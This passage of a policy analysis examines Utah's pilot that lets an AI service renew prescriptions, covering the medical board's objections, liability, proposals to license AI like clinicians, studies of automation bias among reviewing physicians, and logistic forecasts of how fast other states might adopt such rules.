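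The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan beforehand. They also complained that the board members had prepared their letter outside a public meeting.

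The medical board lost because in Utah it only advises the licensing division, whose director had signed the contract. In many earlier disputes over scope of practice, a board of physicians could interpret the law or discipline anyone who violated it, and the other profession had to go to court or to the legislature, whereas Doctronic needed only two officials to agree. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, summed up the reply as "no, you don’t have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

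The board has gained some influence since then. Its members discussed a working group in June, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and the office now takes new proposals to that group. At the same meeting, the national federation of state medical boards told members that it had written guidance only for AI as a tool that assists a clinician, not for AI acting alone. Board member James Sutton, a physician assistant, observed that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

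The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, also asked the board to press for physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous", which fairly describes what the contract provides for.

### Missing records and unclear liability

The most serious medical objection is that the AI may not know enough about the patient. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not last month's kidney test, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

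In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a good argument that requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a stricter standard than the practices it would replace. Many clinics already handle renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and in most states a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The requirement would also exclude some of the patients the service was meant for, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

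The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and ask those who refuse why they did. It also conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what this program treats.

The office's argument that records would add little was weaker. It said the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memo uses as an example of one for which kidney tests matter. The office also proposed in the memo to require current laboratory values for blood thinners and a blood test within 30 days for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It wanted a physician to see patients on blood thinners at about 90 days and twice a year after that. These rules are sensible, but they imply that some drugs on the list do need monitoring.

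In August 2026 Nikhil Jaiswal and colleagues published a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Nonalgorithmic summarizes. They found nothing in the public materials showing that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The system refers a patient automatically only if the AI detects that the case should go to a person. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the patient doesn't know it, the AI has nothing to detect, and the patient has no reason to ask for a physician.

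They also complained that it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, a patient can identify the physician, the license, the board and the insurer. With Doctronic, the blame could fall on the company, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. The contract also waives, for the AI, the usual telehealth requirement to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. A patient who wanted to prove what the chatbot had asked might have to get the company's logs.

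Doctronic's terms of service made this worse. In May, the office found that they disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied any physician-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The office now holds that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

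Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, raised another problem in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Once people have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it got at first. Mello called this "scope creep", which is also what the American Medical Association calls the expansion of nursing. (Utah has since listed Mello among its outside advisers on health AI.)

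### Antidepressants, acne and physical therapy

Utah approved more pilots before it had the Doctronic results. Legion Health may renew prescriptions for non-controlled psychiatric drugs, mainly antidepressants, and August AI also has a refill agreement. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced new pilots and outside evaluators in October 2026. One pilot lets Expect Fitness assess women after childbirth and recommend physical therapy exercises. Another lets Nolla Health diagnose acne and issue a first prescription for it. The office has told the medical board that about 40 more proposals need evaluation.

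| Company | Task | Review at first | Condition for lighter review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | One physician, before release | 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines, and the state's approval |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | One physician, before release, for 250 requests | More than 98 percent agreement, then more than 99 percent over the next 1,000 |
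| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat acne | Two physicians, separately, before release | At least 95 percent agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stop |

Treating acne is a bigger legal step than renewing a prescription, because the AI makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug, but the state has kept the medical risk small. Nolla may prescribe only creams and similar treatments applied to the skin, not the oral drug isotretinoin, which can cause serious birth defects. It must turn away anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The worst likely result of a mistake is a rash or a few months on the wrong cream. Optometrists' authority to use drugs began in much the same way in 1971, with eye drops for eye exams rather than treatment.

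The newer agreements set pass marks, but Doctronic's early results suggest these will be awkward to apply. Its 91 percent agreement rate would have failed all of them, and its 97 percent rate would have passed Nolla's but failed Legion's. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. If two ordinary physicians disagree as often as Doctronic's reviewers seem to have, a program as good as a physician would fail Legion's test. Psychiatric renewals may produce less disagreement, since Legion excludes the riskiest drugs and patients. But a very high agreement rate could also mean that the reviewers had stopped looking closely and were just clicking "approve".

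Nolla's pilot deals with this better than the others, because two physicians must review each case independently. The company must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. Few nurse practitioner laws had anything like that, and legislatures that had freed nurses from supervision did not reimpose it after one bad case.

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The office may, at its discretion, grant two 12-month extensions. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

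No other state appears to have let an AI system renew prescriptions yet. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have sandboxes that could allow it, and Wyoming has also begun waiving rules for AI. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, thinks agencies in other states with sandboxes may end up in disputes like the one in Utah. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it had talked to regulators in Arizona. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services outright.

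### What the federal government has done

The federal requirement for a licensed prescriber and the FDA's authority over medical devices are still obstacles to AI prescribing. The proposed Healthy Technology Act would address both by letting an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state had authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, after an earlier version in 2023, but Congress has not passed it.

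Utah went ahead anyway. Keeping a physician's name on every renewal at least formally satisfies the requirement for a licensed prescriber. Federal regulation of medical devices is harder to avoid. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check its reasoning themselves. But Doctronic's chatbot deals with patients, and by the third stage no professional would check most of its decisions. The company's executives regard its work as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

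The program therefore depends on two agencies choosing not to act, while the laws remain unchanged. Utah's AI office can end the contract at any time and for any reason, and the FDA could decide to act. Doctronic has much less protection than a nurse practitioner in a state that grants full practice authority, and less than IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized after a trial.

Other parts of the federal government are more eager. The health department's research agency, ARPA-H, has started a program to build AI agents that manage heart disease.

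In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate AI of this kind. The paper sorts systems along two axes of risk, whereas the agency's existing device classes form a single scale. It also considers testing an AI system's competence with methods modeled on how clinicians qualify. Such tests would suit a system with many tasks better than trials like those for IDx-DR, which had one task and a fixed set of answers. Utah officials have suggested to their medical board a similar approach, in which the FDA would evaluate a system's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency".

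The FDA also asks whether monitoring after release could make up for weaker evidence beforehand. Regulators have good reason to consider this, because some problems appear only in ordinary use and a company can't study unsupervised care until someone allows it. But monitoring can make up for weaker evidence only if it finds the errors. In Utah, two physicians objected to 13 of the AI's decisions in nine months. For most or all of that time, physicians were checking every renewal before it went out. Reviewers who read only the 5 to 10 percent sample planned for the third stage would probably have seen at most one of those 13 cases, and the patients would already have received the drugs.

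## How far the comparison between human professions and AI holds

Utah's contract with Doctronic provides for lighter review in stages, much as some states let nurse practitioners practice without supervision after a set number of hours. Several researchers and a think tank want to go further and license AI systems roughly as states license clinicians. Physicians' organizations mostly say AI should remain a tool under a doctor's direction. Whether AI is licensed or treated as a tool would also help determine whether the states or the FDA regulate it.

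### Proposals to license AI

In *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022) based their proposal on state rules for nurse practitioners. They worried that device rules would miss failures in ordinary use. They cite an estimate that only 0.5 percent of medical device incidents are reported, and a patient using a diagnostic program alone would have difficulty noticing a wrong answer. They therefore adapted the three state regimes into three levels of oversight, with the FDA choosing a level for each product.

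A low-risk program could work independently, but only on the tasks and patients the FDA had allowed. At the collaborative level, physicians at the clinic would write a protocol, switch the program's individual functions on or off, and decide how much of its work to check. If it diagnosed ear infections and prescribed antibiotics, they might check every tenth prescription and every one for a child. At the supervisory level, a physician would approve every decision in advance. A product with better evidence would get lighter oversight, though software that treats critical conditions might always need a supervisor.

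Morrell and colleagues expected independent AI to widen access and lower costs, as they believed independent nurse practitioners had done. The evidence on nurse practitioners is more mixed. But Morrell and colleagues also point out that a program, unlike a nurse, can treat many patients at once, so the gain in capacity could be much larger.

In a November 2025 article, Shachar later proposed, with Eric Bressman and two other researchers, a license for the AI itself. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI system would take competency tests in place of board examinations, then work under supervision at accredited hospitals in place of a residency. Its license would list the tasks it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Boards could put it on probation, require a patch or revoke the license. Supervising clinicians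 and hospitals would be liable for its riskier work, and developers would be liable for what it did more independently.

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan with a specific pass mark. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to match or beat the median human score on all three parts of the U.S. medical licensing examination. After a supervised trial, it would get a license for a defined scope in one setting and would have to renew that license every year or two. A new federal office would certify competence, and its decisions would bind the states.

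Bergman argues that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because any other use depends on the number of clinicians available. But in his example, a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, the licensed AI might still need a clinician to prescribe. In that case, the license would help less than he suggests, at least until someone widened its scope.

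In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) no longer considers a board-style examination a meaningful benchmark. A model can do very well on one and still invent facts, flatter the user or answer the same question differently on different days. Bergman's plan partly addresses this by also requiring a supervised trial, which would have to provide most of the assurance.

### A bill that reverses the defaults

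*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, would have states license AI companies as health care providers. It grades AI services from L0, which need no license, to L3, which may diagnose and prescribe non-controlled drugs without a human checking each case. The bill describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device", so its comparison of AI with clinicians is also an argument for state control.

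The Cicero Institute presents this as the path that nurse practitioners followed. In some respects it is the opposite:

| | Nurse practitioners | AI under the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | The restriction stays | The company gets a provisional license once the deadline passes |
| Who can expand authority | Usually the legislature | The head of the state licensing division |
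| Who can restrict the whole group | Usually the legislature, by an ordinary majority | The same official, with the votes of six of nine board members |

The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and 90 more to decide, with a possible 30-day extension for ethics review. If it missed the deadline, the company could get a license for up to 90 days by swearing that it met the requirements. Any new rule restricting what licensed AI may do would need written findings that it addressed a real danger in the least restrictive way. Four of the nine board members would be health professionals, four would be experts in fields such as AI or hospital administration, and any four members could block a restriction even if the other five wanted it.

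The bill has safeguards. Companies would normally spend at least two years on a provisional license and would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human before getting a full one. The state could require physicians to review a set number of cases first, and could suspend a company's license without the supermajority if its results got worse. But caps on patient numbers would not apply to some patients referred by a physician, including those with several chronic conditions, who are among the most likely to be harmed by a mistake.

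ALEC, an organization of mostly conservative state legislators, has posted much the same text under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted the draft, which would need task force votes and board approval to become official ALEC model policy.

### What physicians' organizations want

The American College of Physicians said in 2024 that AI should not replace physicians' decisions (Medical Xpress, *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it*, 2024). The AMA's standing policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), similarly says that medical decisions should "with few exceptions" have a qualified human in the loop. It defines that human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, which would exclude a nurse practitioner even in a state where nurse practitioners work independently.

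Tyroch, a physician, cited Utah's program and Cicero's bill when asking the AMA to write model laws against AI prescribing in place of a physician. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws requiring that AI tools work "at the direction of the treating physician" (*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine*, 2026). In October, the association published a framework under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). The next month, it announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). The framework and the licensing policy are compatible if evidence can earn AI more tasks on a physician's team without ever letting it replace the physician.

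The AMA has also called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. Keeping AI under device rules has advantages for patients, since the FDA can require evidence before sale and apply one standard nationwide. It would also leave the practice of medicine to physicians, which is presumably one reason the AMA favors it. But Bressman argues that device rules suit programs with a narrow task. By April 2026, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI models.

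### Where a program differs from a nurse

A flaw in a program can affect every patient whose case triggers it, while a nurse's misunderstanding affects only that nurse's patients. Suppose one nurse in 1,000 wrongly believes that a certain drug is safe in kidney disease. If 1,000 nurses each see 100 patients with kidney disease, about 100 patients are in danger. If a single program sees all 100,000 patients instead, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it has the same flaw and endangers all of them. The average harm is the same, but a regulator could reasonably fear the program more.

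However, thousands of identical errors by an AI system are easier to notice than one nurse's errors, and a company can correct them all at once. Physicians' errors aren't fully independent either, as the overprescribing of opioids from the 1990s showed. The danger of repeated errors is therefore a good reason to limit how many decisions a new system may make until someone has checked its mistakes for patterns, but a weaker reason to require a human signature forever.

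A program can also change overnight. Nurses change more slowly, and a license doesn't usually lapse because its holder has developed a bad habit. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA reconsider the level of oversight only if an unplanned change gave the software a new intended use, so an update that made it worse at its existing job might not prompt a review. Bressman's group would repeat the tests every year, which is slow when companies release new models every few months. It would be better to repeat the whole test before each update, which is possible for a program though not for a nurse.

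That requires knowing when an update has happened. The Cicero bill would make companies keep a record of every version for two years, but it exempts outside components that the companies cannot inspect, such as general-purpose language models. In a medical chatbot, changes to the language model may matter most.

Nor does a program have a license that it would mind losing. The usual answer is to make the company pay, and losing its permits did help end Cruise's robotaxi business. But the insurance has to fit the scale of the work. The Cicero Institute gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable coverage, which is sensible for one doctor. If a single flaw injured 100 patients, $3 million would come to $30,000 each. (The bill does tell regulators to consider how many patients a company sees.)

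Nurse practitioners live and vote in every legislative district, and AI systems don't. This difference may matter less than it seems, since hospitals' political spending was more closely linked to looser nursing laws than nurses' own spending was. Hospitals and technology companies could spend money to loosen the rules for AI. But they would have no sympathetic worker to point to who would lose a livelihood if the law became stricter. Nurses have usually fought physicians over scope, but they may also join physicians in opposing software that could do nurses' work.

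AI's clearest advantage is that developers can test it on far more cases, at far lower cost. By the arithmetic used for Utah's 250 cases, no serious errors in 30,000 cases would mean a serious error rate of at most about one in 10,000. A hospital can also run a program on its doctors' cases without showing them its decisions or affecting patients, then compare the answers later. AI companies can therefore gather some of their evidence before a state lets their systems work alone, which nurse practitioners could not do.

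Even large tests that use complete written records, or information a doctor has already collected, can miss the difficulties people have in using a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models working alone on the written scenarios identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Those consulting the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models were older, but a newer model would still lack any symptoms the user didn't mention.

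### Whether the reviewing human adds safety

Most of these proposals rely on physicians to catch the AI's mistakes, at least at first. In August 2026 Emanuel and others argued in *JAMA* that keeping humans in the loop may worsen outcomes, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some cognitive medical tasks by 2030. But John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop". Experiments give each side some support.

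Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases. Those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those using only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it evidently did not use it as well as they could have.

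The same group's follow-up, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 physicians on what to do next for a patient. This time the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, so the AI clearly improved their decisions. They scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the confidence interval ran from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, too wide to establish whether adding a physician improved on GPT-4's decisions.

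In both trials the AI advised and the physician wrote the answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google that came closer to supervision. An AI system interviewed actors playing patients and drafted a plan, which a primary care physician then edited and approved. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other physicians did the same job under the same supervision. Across 60 scenarios, the supervised AI produced better final decisions than the supervised clinicians. These clinicians worked by text under unfamiliar rules, which probably held them back. Because both groups were supervised, the main comparison doesn't show how much the supervisors contributed.

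Other experiments tested whether doctors would notice errors planted in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half received correct advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate mistakes in three of them. The first group averaged 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and their course had covered how to judge it critically.

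Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. AI errors in a clinic are much rarer than the planted errors in this study, so reviewers there would have even less reason to stay alert.

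Some errors are also hard for a reviewer to see. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real requests from doctors to specialists. The worst models gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22 percent of cases, while the best were safer than generalist physicians. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. To catch an omission in a plan that looks sensible, a reviewer has to think of the missing test unprompted, which takes most of the work of seeing the patient.

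Reviewers may lose the skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study wasn't randomized, and other changes could explain part of the fall. But if using the AI caused even part of it, a requirement for human backup becomes less useful the longer people rely on the machine.

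The most encouraging results come from having AI check the human's work rather than the reverse. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without the warnings. Patients' reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study.

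*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in many fields and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A human reviewer who makes an AI's work safer today may therefore no longer do so as the AI improves.

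A little arithmetic shows why. Let *e* be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of good decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a model gets 2 percent of decisions wrong and a reviewer corrects half of those, review prevents ten errors in every 1,000 cases. If the same reviewer also wrongly overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions, review adds almost ten new errors. With a better model that gets only 0.2 percent of decisions wrong, the reviewer would prevent one error and still add about ten.

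Errors shouldn't all count equally, because some do much more harm than others. In Utah, the first physician's objection was usually a request for more information, such as a laboratory result, which is far less serious for a patient than a wrong dose of a blood thinner. Physicians there also agreed with each other, against the AI, in 13 cases flagged for safety, so their review was catching some problems. Review of this kind is probably worthwhile as long as it catches serious errors and its false alarms do little harm. A physician who knows something the AI doesn't, such as the result of last month's kidney test, is also much more useful than one who rereads the AI's summary.

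None of these experiments randomly assigned real patients to receive AI decisions with or without a physician's approval, which is the comparison a legislator needs. Most also used models that are now well out of date. In the meantime, a regulator could measure *c* directly by adding known errors to a reviewer's queue, much as airports test their screeners with images of weapons. If reviewers missed most of the errors, their signatures would do more to protect the company from blame than to keep patients safe.

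### Which lessons carry over

AI, like a human profession, doesn't gain the authority to practice just by being competent. The AMA's objection to licensing AI as a physician doesn't depend on test scores, so better results alone won't remove it. People who would lose work or income will also oppose AI, as they have opposed other professions, whatever the experiments show.

Nominal supervision is an even weaker safeguard for AI. A program can make far more decisions than a nurse under the same supervisor, and the experiments suggest that even a reviewer who reads every case may approve many of its mistakes. A rule that requires human supervision needs to specify what information the supervisor gets, how much time they have and how many errors they must catch.

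Starting with narrow, low-risk tasks also makes sense for AI, but supervised transition periods don't carry over as well. A nurse keeps the experience gained over 4,000 supervised hours, whereas a company can replace a model that has been approved to work unsupervised. The count of supervised hours should restart after a major update, unless the new version passes the same tests.

Nurses' gains have lasted, but they are a poor guide to AI while a company like Doctronic depends on a contract that the state can end at will. The Cicero bill would change that by giving companies a license, a presumption in their favor and a board that could block new limits. Hospitals often kept physicians involved after the law stopped requiring it, but that experience may not apply to a company that sells directly to patients, because it has no medical staff to persuade. It does need to attract customers, which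 Doctronic has been slow to do.

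## A forecast of when and how human-in-the-loop rules will weaken

Washington began letting pharmacists vaccinate in 1994, and within about 15 years all 50 states allowed it. Twenty-two years after New Mexico let psychologists prescribe, only six other states had done the same. Utah now seems to be the only state that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. How soon half the states follow depends heavily on whether the change spreads more like pharmacist vaccination or psychologist prescribing.

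### How fast earlier changes spread

New laws often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the most reluctant states are left. The logistic curve describes that pattern:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of states that have adopted a change by year t, m is the year when half have adopted it, and k is the speed. The constant e is about 2.718. Rearranging the formula gives

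k(t − m) = ln(p / (1 − p))

so two dates with known counts are enough to work out k and m.

Take optometrists' authority to treat eye disease with drugs. West Virginia acted first, in March 1976. One state in 50 is a share of 0.02, which makes the right-hand side −3.89. The last state was Massachusetts, whose governor signed its law on July 31, 1997, according to Healio's *Massachusetts final state to pass TPA legislation* (1997). The curve never quite reaches 100 percent, so the calculation has to use the day before, when 49 states had acted and the right-hand side was +3.89. The two dates are 21.4 years apart:

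k = (3.89 + 3.89) / 21.4 ≈ 0.36

m ≈ 1976.2 + 3.89 / 0.36 ≈ 1987

On this curve, half the states had acted about 11 years after the first did. The same method works for the other changes, and the last three columns of the table show how AI prescribing would spread at each speed, starting from Utah in January 2026.

| Change | Counts used | k | Years from first state to half | Half the states allow some AI prescribing | States by end of 2030 | States by end of 2035 |
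|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists: vaccines | 1 in 1994, 49 in October 2009 | 0.51 | 8 | 2034 | 10 | 38 |
| Optometrists: drugs for treatment | 1 in March 1976, 49 in July 1997 | 0.36 | 11 | 2037 | 6 | 22 |
| Optometrists: lasers | 1 in 1998, 17 in 2026 | 0.12 | 34 | 2060 | 2 | 3 |
| Psychologists: psychiatric drugs | 1 in 2002, 7 in 2024 | 0.09 | 41 | 2067 | 2 | 2 |

A 33-year spread is too wide to be a very useful forecast. The estimates in the two slow rows also depend on half the states eventually agreeing, which has not yet happened with either lasers or psychologists' prescribing.

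The starting date for pharmacists is also uncertain. *The Implementation of the Professional Role of the Community Pharmacist* says the first formal, continuing vaccination training for pharmacists began in Washington in 1994, but other states may already have allowed pharmacists to vaccinate. *Shooting from the 'Scrip* (Stoecker, 2021) notes that many states let pharmacists give injections before their laws explicitly mentioned vaccines. If any state allowed pharmacists to vaccinate before 1994, the change took longer to spread than the table suggests.

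In May 1985, Iowa became only the sixth state to let optometrists treat patients with drugs, according to Cooper's *1971 - 2011: Forty-Year History of Scope Expansion into Medical Eye Care*. The optometrists' curve implies 18 or 19 states by then. Adoption was much slower than the curve for the first nine years and faster for the next twelve. If we instead draw the curve through the sixth and 49th states, the halfway point falls in about 1989, 13 years after West Virginia's law, and the matching date for AI would move from 2037 to 2039.

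Someone forecasting in 1985 would have done worse. A curve fitted to the first and sixth states would have predicted half the states by 1995 and 49 by 2014, but optometrists had won in all 50 by 1997. So the fact that only seven states let psychologists prescribe in 22 years doesn't prove that the practice will stay rare. Whatever happens in the first few years after Utah will also be weak evidence about the long run.

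### What the curves leave out

The table includes only changes that spread beyond their first state. It omits campaigns that never won a state or stopped after one. Washington, for instance, stopped admitting new legal technicians after eight years. A change that has reached only one state is therefore less likely to reach 25 than these four examples suggest.

Utah may not count as a first state, because its program rests on a contract rather than a statute. Optometry has some close parallels. Cooper recounts that Indiana's attorney general decided in July 1946 that existing state law let optometrists use drugs. The first statute specifically allowing them to use drugs for diagnosis came 25 years later, in Rhode Island. Oklahoma's optometry board accepted in February 1988 that qualified optometrists could use lasers, a decade before the date in the table. Counting from the board's decision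 raises the time to reach half the states from 34 years to 46.

An official's reading of the law can remain in effect for decades while few others copy it. The Utah Department of Commerce describes its 12-month pilots as a way to gather data "before making permanent changes to state law". The count hasn't started yet if it should begin with the first permanent law.

States also copy one another. The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1994), written when the state's legislature was considering whether to let optometrists use drugs in patient care, has one chapter on other states' experience and another on patient safety. Copying can speed up a change, as it seems to have done for optometrists after 1985. It also means that 30 states with the same law have not made 30 independent judgments that the law is safe. Many of the bills to license medical AI, including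 those in Iowa and Idaho, come from a Cicero Institute template, the Associated Press reported, so a serious flaw in the template could appear in several states at once.

The number of states that allow a new kind of prescriber doesn't show how much each state allows. *A compilation of the laws currently regulating TPA use by optometrists* covers a time when 25 states had laws on treatment. Optometrists could prescribe antimicrobial eye drops in all 25, steroids in 21, glaucoma drugs in ten and oral drugs in eight. According to the American Optometric Association, New York was the last state to allow oral drugs, decades after eye drops had become routine. Similarly, half the states could allow "some AI prescribing" in 2037 but limit it to little more than skin creams and blood-pressure pills.

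Federal action could make the state curves irrelevant. In 2020 it overrode many states' age limits on pharmacists' vaccinations, but the FDA could instead restrict AI. Penn LDI argues that Doctronic's renewal system is a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. If the FDA enforced that view, the company would need its permission to operate in any state. Congress could instead pass the pending bill that would let AI qualify as a prescriber, although ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that each state would still have to authorize it.

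A change in the law can take time to affect patients. Stoecker compared flu vaccination rates among people aged 65 and over in states that had explicitly authorized pharmacists to vaccinate and states that had not yet done so. Authorization raised the rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the effect was not measurable until two years after the law took effect. Where patients first needed an individual prescription from a doctor, the rate was 1.7 points lower, enough to cancel the gain. The exact figures are uncertain because people reported their own vaccinations, but this is some of the better evidence on the effect of requiring a doctor's signature. A state that let AI draft prescription renewals but required a physician to approve each one might see very little benefit.

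Stoecker also found no effect from older laws that let pharmacists give drugs in general but did not mention vaccines. Pharmacists may have been waiting for explicit permission. Hospitals and insurers could be just as cautious about an AI system that operates under a state's promise not to enforce its rules.

Legislatures seldom repeal permanent laws, however. Cooper counted more than 180 laws that widened optometrists' scope between 1971 and 2011 and found that no legislature had later cut back or repealed any of them. Opponents had bargained for expiry dates in some, but none of those dates ended the optometrists' authority. Cooper worked for the optometrists' national association, though a repeal would be hard to hide. Finding no repeals among 180 laws suggests a true repeal rate below about 2 percent, by the same arithmetic used for Utah's 250 reviews. The laws were not independent, so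 the uncertainty is larger than that calculation implies. The figure also applies only to statutes, and waivers and permits have proved much easier to withdraw.

### Which precedent AI resembles

Renewing a prescription is closer to giving a flu shot than to treating depression. A physician can write most of the rules in advance, including which drugs and doses are allowed and which answers should send the patient to a doctor. Renewal is a little more complicated than a flu shot because the patient's kidney function may have worsened since the last prescription. But the task is narrow enough that its human-in-the-loop rules could follow the pharmacists' curve.

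AI also avoids the years of training that held psychologists back from using their new authority. A company with permission in one state can open in a second state as soon as the law there allows. It doesn't need thousands of local practitioners, but it also won't have them asking their legislators for help.

Pharmacy chains wanted pharmacists to vaccinate, and AI prescribing is beginning to attract a similarly powerful buyer in Medicare. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an eight-page plan for paying for clinical AI that Medicare's agency published in November 2026. The plan would start with lower-risk uses, allow more autonomy where evidence supports it, and pay for results in areas such as chronic disease and prevention. The agency also seeks national standards so that developers would not face different rules in each state.

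The plan's safety test is "better than today", which is easier to pass than it sounds because care today includes long waits, missed appointments and patients who stop taking their pills. A system slightly worse than a good doctor could still be better than what many patients now get. The makers of defibrillators benefited from the same comparison, and nurse practitioners tried to use it too. Much will depend on whether regulators compare AI with a doctor the patient could actually see.

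Utah's officials can make a similar argument from shortages. The Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents live in areas without adequate mental health care. Shortages helped most of the professions in this history, but they were also severe in southeastern states that kept their limits on nurse practitioners. This suggests that a shortage helps more with getting a bill introduced than with getting it passed.

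The opposition is as well organized as any that optometrists faced. The AMA wants every AI tool to work under the treating physician, and the American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, has objected to Utah's program. Physicians have less income at stake in prescription renewals than ophthalmologists have in laser procedures, since many clinics treat renewals as a chore. They may oppose AI renewals anyway, because a state that accepts them will find it harder to refuse the next request.

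A patient's death would also do more damage to AI than to a profession. Ezekiel Emanuel, who expects AI to overtake doctors at many tasks, concedes that people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Britain's reversal on physician associates followed a few identifiable deaths, even though people had provided the care.

These points suggest that AI will gain authority to renew prescriptions more slowly than pharmacists gained authority to give vaccines but faster than optometrists gained authority to use drugs, with a real chance that it takes much longer. Authority to write first prescriptions will probably spread more like optometrists' authority to use drugs or lasers.

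### What other people expect

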